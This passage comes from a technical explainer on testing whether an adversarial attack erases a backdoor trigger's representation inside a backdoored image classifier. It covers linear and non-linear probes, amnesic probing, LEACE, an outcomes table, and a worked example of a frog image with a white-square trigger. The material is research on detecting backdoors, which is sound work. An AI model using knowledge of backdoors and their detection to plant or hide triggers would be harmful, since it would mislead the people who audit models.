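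These experiments can also wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use the trigger component. Makelov and colleagues cite work showing that normally inactive parts of a language model can take over when another part is disabled. If removing the trigger component from an attacked image changes nothing, a similar backup could be hiding the component's effect.

### What a probe can and cannot show

The tests so far all depend on one direction per layer, but the attack might leave the trigger represented in some other form. To check for this, researchers can use a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether the image carries the trigger. They can train a linear probe and a small non-linear network on attacked images, then test both on attacked images they have not seen. A probe trained before the attack could fail just because the attack changed the form of the information.

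The probe can learn to recognise PGD's noise if the images without a trigger are unattacked, or the predicted class if they end in different classes from the triggered images. One solution is to attack clean frogs twice. A targeted attack first moves them into "airplane", up to the same margin as the triggered frogs, and the ordinary attack then moves them out again. Both groups then consist of frogs that the model once classified as "airplane" and that PGD returned to "frog". In WaNet models, the first attack may itself activate the trigger direction, so images with a high q after that attack should be dropped.

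A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. PGD leaves a white square visible in the picture, so a probe on the early layers will almost certainly find it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021 to test whether a model uses a property. They removed the property from a language model's activations and measured whether its predictions changed. They found that how easily a probe could find a property was a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depended on it.

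A probe's failure to detect the trigger doesn't prove that the attack erased its representation either. Suppose that two activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when the trigger is present and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is absent. Both groups average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them, so a linear probe can't reliably detect the trigger. A non-linear probe can detect it every time, based on whether the signs match. But a small non-linear probe could also fail if the trigger is encoded in a more complicated way, if there are too few training images, or if the probe is applied to the wrong layer or token.

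The same limit applies to methods that erase a concept deliberately. LEACE (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) changes activations as little as possible while guaranteeing that no linear classifier can predict the concept from them better than a constant guess. For a property that is either present or absent, this requires making the average activation the same in both cases. Removing the full trigger direction at a layer also makes these averages equal, so a linear probe trained there must fail, even if later non-linear layers can still detect the trigger.

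Adding 5%, 10% and 20% of r⊥ to the round-trip images tests how sensitive a probe is, because these examples contain a known trace of the trigger. If a probe reliably detects the 10% trace but finds nothing in the attacked triggered images, less than about a tenth of the trigger's shift probably remains along r⊥. Information about the trigger could still remain in other forms.

### From results to outcomes

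The table applies to a single layer and assumes that the controls passed. If random directions or the round-trip images give the same results as r⊥, the results do not show whether the attack removed the trigger representation.

| Share left (q) | Restoring the component | Removing what is left | Attack with q held at 1 | Probes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Target class returns | Little effect | Mostly fails | Find nothing | Erased, and the attack probably had to erase it |
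| Near 0 | Target class returns | Little effect | Succeeds | Find nothing | Erased, though the attack could have worked without this |
| Near 0 | Target class returns | Little effect | Either | Find the trigger | Erased along r⊥, with an unread trace elsewhere |
| Near 0 | Little effect | Little effect | Succeeds | Find the trigger | Present but unread, in a form that r⊥ misses |
| Near 1 | Nothing to restore | Little effect | Succeeds | Find the trigger | Present but unread |
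| Near 1 | Nothing to restore | New class's lead grows strongly | Succeeds | Find the trigger | Outvoted |
| Around 0.5 | New class's lead shrinks | New class's lead grows | Either | Find the trigger | Partly erased, with the rest outvoted |

The frog with the white square is an example of the "outvoted" row. Before the attack, the model gives it 12 points for airplane and 5 for frog. Removing r⊥ at layer 6 takes away the square's 8 points, so the component passes the first check. After the attack, the model gives 9 points for airplane and 14 for frog, and q is 0.9.

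Restoring the missing tenth raises the airplane score by 0.8 points, which reduces frog's lead from 5 points to 4.2. Removing the remaining nine tenths lowers the airplane score from 9 to 1.8 and widens frog's lead to 12.2. Changes of the same length in random directions shift the lead by about 0.1. The attack succeeds on 97% of such images normally and on 94% when q is held at 1. A linear probe detects the square in 99% of these images.

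The attack moved the balance between the two classes by 12 points, from 7 in favour of airplane to 5 in favour of frog. Only 0.8 points came from the lost tenth of the trigger, while 9 came from the higher frog score and 2.2 from weakening other evidence for airplane. Each tenth of the component still adds 0.8 points to the airplane score, as it did before the attack, so the later layers still respond fully to the square. If removing the remaining nine tenths had lowered the airplane score by only 0.3 points, the same q and probe result would have meant that the trigger was present but the later layers barely used it.
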